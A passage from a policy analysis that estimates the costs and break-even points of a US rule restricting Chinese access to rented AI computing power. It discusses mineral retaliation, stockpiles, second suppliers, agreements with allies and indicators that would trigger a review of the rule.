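| Wider package, one year | $20 billion | $6.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
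| Wider package, five years, damage halving | $39 billion | $10.0 billion | $9.1 billion |

With a wider package, retaliation costs more than lost sales. Such a package is also less likely, because it would hurt China's own exporters and end the truce. If the rule raises the package's probability by only 5 percentage points, the one-year version adds $1 billion and the break-even is $2.9 billion, barely above the central case.

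### Common mistakes, on the same numbers

| Mistake | Wrong entry | Correct entry | Break-even per month with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting retaliation that would have come anyway | 50% × $3.4 billion = $1.7 billion | 20% × $3.4 billion = $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Adding single-mineral losses | 20% × $14.5 billion = $2.9 billion | 20% × a joint estimate | $4.6 billion |
| Treating lost market value as a year's income | $25 billion | $2.0 billion | $23.5 billion |
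| Counting gross sales as a loss | $53 billion | $2.0 billion | $49 billion |

The $14.5 billion is the sum of the USGS's separate loss estimates for the 17 minerals that China had restricted. The loss from banning them all at once could be far higher or lower.

For the market-value row, we assume that investors expect Nvidia to lose $2 billion of profit every year. At a discount rate of 8%, its market value should immediately fall by $2 billion ÷ 0.08, or $25 billion.

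All four mistakes make the rule look worse, at least on these numbers, but its supporters can make mistakes that favour it. Treating the six-month delay in computing power as a delay in models would cut the break-even to $0.5 billion. Crediting the rule with the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba had already failed to get for their overseas data centres would raise the computing power denied from 0.68 million to 1.8 million H200s. If the delay grew in proportion, the break-even would fall to about $1.0 billion.

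### Lowering the cost beforehand

Stockpiles of minor metals can cost far less than the damage they prevent. In the 2024 USGS scenario, users outside China lose 39.5% of their gallium. Releasing another 20 tonnes would reduce that to 27.5%. At the average American import price in 2025, about $600 a kilogram, 20 tonnes would cost $12 million. If the loss of GDP fell in proportion, the stock would save about $0.9 billion in a cut-off. Buying close to a year's American imports would push up the price, but the stock would still be worth buying at five times the cost.

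With a 50% chance of a ban, the expected saving is nearly $0.5 billion. An assessment of the stockpile should use the full 50%, because the metal would help no matter what caused the ban. Only the 20-point rise in that chance counts when assessing the chip rule, so the stockpile reduces the rule's cost by about $0.2 billion.

The United States has started to spend on this. In July 2025 Congress gave the national defence stockpile $2 billion for critical minerals. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a reserve for civilian manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank and about $1.7 billion of private money. These sums are far larger than the expected retaliation cost of one chip rule, but charging either programme to the rule in full would overstate the rule's cost, because the programmes also protect against many other risks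 and the government can sell the minerals later.

Second suppliers cost more and take longer. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and to lend it $150 million. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth material in magnets. If the market price were $60, the government would pay $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. After its own dispute with China, Japan invested $250 million in Lynas in 2011 through a state agency and a trading company, and the company's Malaysian plant started production two years later. A supplier that a government begins to finance today will do little to limit the effect of a ban in January 2027.

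Agreement with allies can reduce leakage as well as friction. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An agreement with Malaysia alone could therefore cover most of the visible capacity, at least until the tenants move. BIS has given governments some reason to cooperate. When it reviews licences for the five newly restricted countries, it considers how well each one enforces export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Agreements with mineral producers also help, but they would have been more useful if signed a few years earlier. President Trump was still promoting mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan the day after BIS released the rule.

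Phasing in a control has no direct cost, but it gives the target time to prepare. The rule lets shipments already on their way proceed if they arrive within 30 days, according to WilmerHale, and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. That should avoid a repeat of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20. Advance notice is less risky for rented computing than for chips or memory, because a Chinese company can stockpile hardware before a ban but can't store computing time. At most, it can rush to finish a training run before February.

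The 90 days may still be too short for smaller operators. A Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times that it had become difficult to find enough customers outside China and America, TechRadar reports. Bankers are also reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, another Singapore company, would use to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times. Those losses fall on Singapore, so they aren't counted in the American total, but they could make Singapore's government less willing to help.

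### When to review the rule

An agency should decide in advance which results would make it reconsider, so that it can't explain away whatever happens. The triggers below are illustrative:

| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | Trigger for review | Input to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rented capacity that BIS licenses | Operators have until 17 February 2027 | More than 40% | Computing power denied |
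| Price of a rack of Nvidia B300s in China compared with abroad | About 4.7 times | Below 3 times, with no new legal supply | Leakage |
| Nvidia's growth forecast for its next financial year | 75% | Below 70%, or a build-up of unsold chips | Lost profit |
| China's suspended mineral controls | Expire on 10 and 27 January 2027 | Either suspension lapses | Retaliation |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | About 6.5 months | No wider a year after the February deadline | Value of delay |

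The price comparison uses TechRadar's figures of about $600,000 for a rack abroad and $2.8 million in China in October, before the rule. The gap should narrow if smuggling increases, but it could also narrow because Huawei's chips have improved. Analysts should therefore investigate a low price in China before concluding that enforcement has failed.

BIS will have some data that outsiders lack. American-owned companies that receive chips without a licence in the five restricted countries must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of their checks on data centres. A sudden rise in chip imports in a country outside the five would be another warning, and National Law Review notes that the rule includes a procedure for adding destinations.

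Retaliation may be harder to spot than a lapsed suspension. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann 2025) describes how Beijing can put pressure on a few little-known firms in small, opaque markets without announcing sanctions. The agency should therefore also track how long American manufacturers wait for magnets and speciality metals, and compare those waits with those of buyers in countries that have no such dispute with China. A slowdown only in American deliveries after a chip rule would be better evidence of retaliation than a worldwide delay, which could come from a strike, a flood or a backlog at the licensing office.
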